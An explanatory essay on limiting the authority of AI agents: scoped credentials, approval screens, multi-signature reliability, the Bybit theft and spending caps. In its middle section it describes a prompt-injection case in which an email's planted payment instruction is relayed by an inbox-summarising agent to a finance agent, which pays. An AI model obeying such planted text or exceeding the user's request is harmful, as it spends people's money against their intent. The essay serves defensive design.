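An agent needs a credential to act. A standing credential works for any task until someone revokes it, while a delegated credential gives the agent a limited part of a person's authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* favours issuing authority only when a specific action needs it, with limits on the operation, the recipient and the time. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the second should never receive more authority than the first had.

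In one of the review's examples, a user asks an agent for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, with a limit of $1,500, and the agent finds one for $847. With the user's card number, the agent could buy anything. A credential for up to $1,500 at an airline would prevent most misuse but would still let the agent buy the wrong flight. If the user approves $847 for one particular flight, the agent has no choice over the flight or the price.

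Agents need such narrow limits because they read text written by strangers. In another of the review's examples, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user only wanted a summary. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of the wrong party. A credential that only allowed reading the inbox would have stopped the payment, even if no program had recognised the email as malicious.

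An approval request has to name the exact action, because a clerk who sees only "Allow this action?" doesn't know what they are authorizing. The review recommends showing the operation, the recipient, the details and the sources that influenced the request, along with options to edit or refuse it.

The system has to tie the approval to the details being approved, or the agent could change them afterwards. Link asks the customer to approve again if the amount rises. AP2 includes a hash of the basket in what the user signs, so the merchant can detect any change. GitHub records the changes that a reviewer approved and can cancel the approval if they are altered, but administrators have to turn on cancellation.

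Even a precise credential can't capture everything the user wanted. The review found no standard way to pass the original request to a payment service in a form the service can check. The service could refuse a charge above $1,500 but couldn't check whether a cheaper flight was available.

### Two signatures and no reader

Requiring a second signature seems to double the scrutiny, but it may add very little. Suppose each of two signers approves 90 percent of requests without reading them. If they do so independently, the share of requests that nobody reads is

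0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or 81 percent.

If two signers each read 10 percent of requests and always skip the same ones, 90 percent go unread and the second signer contributes nothing. Even if they divided the work so that they never read the same request, 80 percent would go unread.

Persuading signers to read more requests helps far more than adding signers. If signers choose which requests to skip independently, two who each skip half leave 25 percent unread by anyone. If each skips 90 percent, 14 signers are needed to leave less than 25 percent unread.

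Real signers probably miss many of the same problems, since both are likely to skip requests that look routine and each may assume that the other has checked. A signer who does read a request may still not notice a problem. In the experiment that Anthropic commissioned on approval prompts, about 86 percent of testers let a dangerous command through. If every command had needed approval from two such people, deciding independently, about 75 percent of the dangerous ones would still have passed.

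### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI blamed the North Korean government's hackers in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), Bybit kept the funds in a multi-signature wallet that needed approval from at least three people. The signers gave the required approvals, but their screens showed a different transaction from the one they were signing.

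Bybit (2025) announced that forensic investigators had traced the deception to the systems of Safe, which supplied the wallet software. Bybit had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but two outside security firms found no sign of a break-in at Bybit's own systems, and Safe confirmed the findings, as DL News reported.

The calculation above assumes that the request a signer reads is the real one. At Bybit, three signers could have read every word on the screen and still approved the theft. A fourth or fifth signer who saw the same false request would probably have made no difference.

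A second display that the attacker can't alter is a better safeguard. AP2 requires the consent screen to run without a language model, but lets one company operate both that screen and the shopping agent. In June, Ledger (2026) released a toolkit that lets an agent prepare a cryptocurrency transfer, but a person has to check it on the screen of a separate device and confirm it there. The keys stay in that device. According to SiliconANGLE's *Ledger launches Agent Stack to keep AI agents away from crypto keys* (2026), Ledger argues that funds can't move without this confirmation even if someone takes over the agent's software.

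The Bybit case suggests a limit to that argument. The exchange used a Ledger device too, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM. An executive at Chainalysis, which helped trace the money, told the magazine that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. An independent screen protects signers only if they look at it and it describes the transaction in terms they understand.

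Meta's shopping agent, Muse, makes approval more convenient. It pays through Link, and Stripe says users approve the total of each purchase in the chat interface. Whether this is safe depends on how well Meta has separated the approval request from the agent, so that a manipulated agent can't change what the user sees.

### Delay, lost keys and absent people

Waiting for a signature slows a system down. By default, automated tests don't run on code from GitHub's Copilot coding agent until a person clicks a button, because the tests may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub acknowledged in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) that this "slows down the feedback loop", and it gave administrators a setting to skip the approval.

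A system that fails closed also stops when people are asleep, ill or on holiday. The choice of *k* and *n* determines how often that happens. As an illustration, suppose each key holder has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable when a payment is due, and each key has a 1 percent chance of falling into a thief's hands, all independently:

| Rule | Chance that too few people are available | Chance that a thief gets enough keys |
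|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| 2 of 2 | 19 percent | 0.01 percent |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8 percent | 0.03 percent |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9 percent | 0.001 percent |

Requiring both of two key holders to sign makes theft much harder but nearly doubles the chance of a stoppage. Adding a spare key holder solves most of that problem with little loss of security, and requiring any three of five key holders is better than a single key against both theft and stoppages. The advantage shrinks if the risks are connected, for instance because everyone takes the same public holiday or keeps their key in the same office.

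Losing keys is worse than a delay. If two holders in a 2-of-3 arrangement lose their keys and have no backups, nobody can ever move the money. A bank customer who loses a signing device can prove their identity and get another, but only because the bank has the power to replace it. Giving no one that power makes the signature requirement harder to waive, but it also makes lost keys harder to recover from.

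Most organisations want a way to proceed when someone whose approval is needed is absent. On GitHub, if a reviewer requests changes and then isn't available, the default settings let anyone with write access dismiss the review. This keeps work moving, but it also lets a programmer dismiss a review simply because they disagree with it. Administrators can restrict dismissals to named people, but then one of those people has to be available.

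### Pressure for a standing credential

The easiest way to end the delays is to give the agent a credential that always works, such as a copy of the clerk's signing key in the invoice example.

Many agents start out with such a credential. Firerun's *Vercel Connect Now Mints a Separate Stripe Key for Each Agent* (2026) reports that, according to the web hosting company Vercel, most apps and agents use Stripe's default key, which has full access to the account. That estimate may not be neutral, because Vercel sells a new service that creates a restricted key for each agent, such as one that can read charges for a daily revenue report but can't change anything.

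*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that asking for approval too often leads people to grant broad permissions that the system remembers. It proposes sorting actions by risk. An agent could read information with a narrow credential, while payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and software releases would each need new approval from the owner.

A company with hundreds of small payments a day might find human approval too slow and let the agent make some of them alone. This can be reasonable, because a clerk who approves 200 payments without reading them protects nobody, and the bank can enforce a payment limit even when nobody is paying attention. If 180 of the 200 payments are below $500 and the agent can make those itself, the clerk has time to read the other 20.

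A limit on each payment isn't enough, though. An agent that follows a malicious instruction could make 1,000 payments of $499 and lose almost half a million dollars in a day. The company also needs a limit on total spending. Link's wallet can cap spending per transaction, per day and per 30 days. With a daily cap of $20,000, the agent could lose at most $20,000 a day without a person's approval, as long as it can't raise the cap itself.
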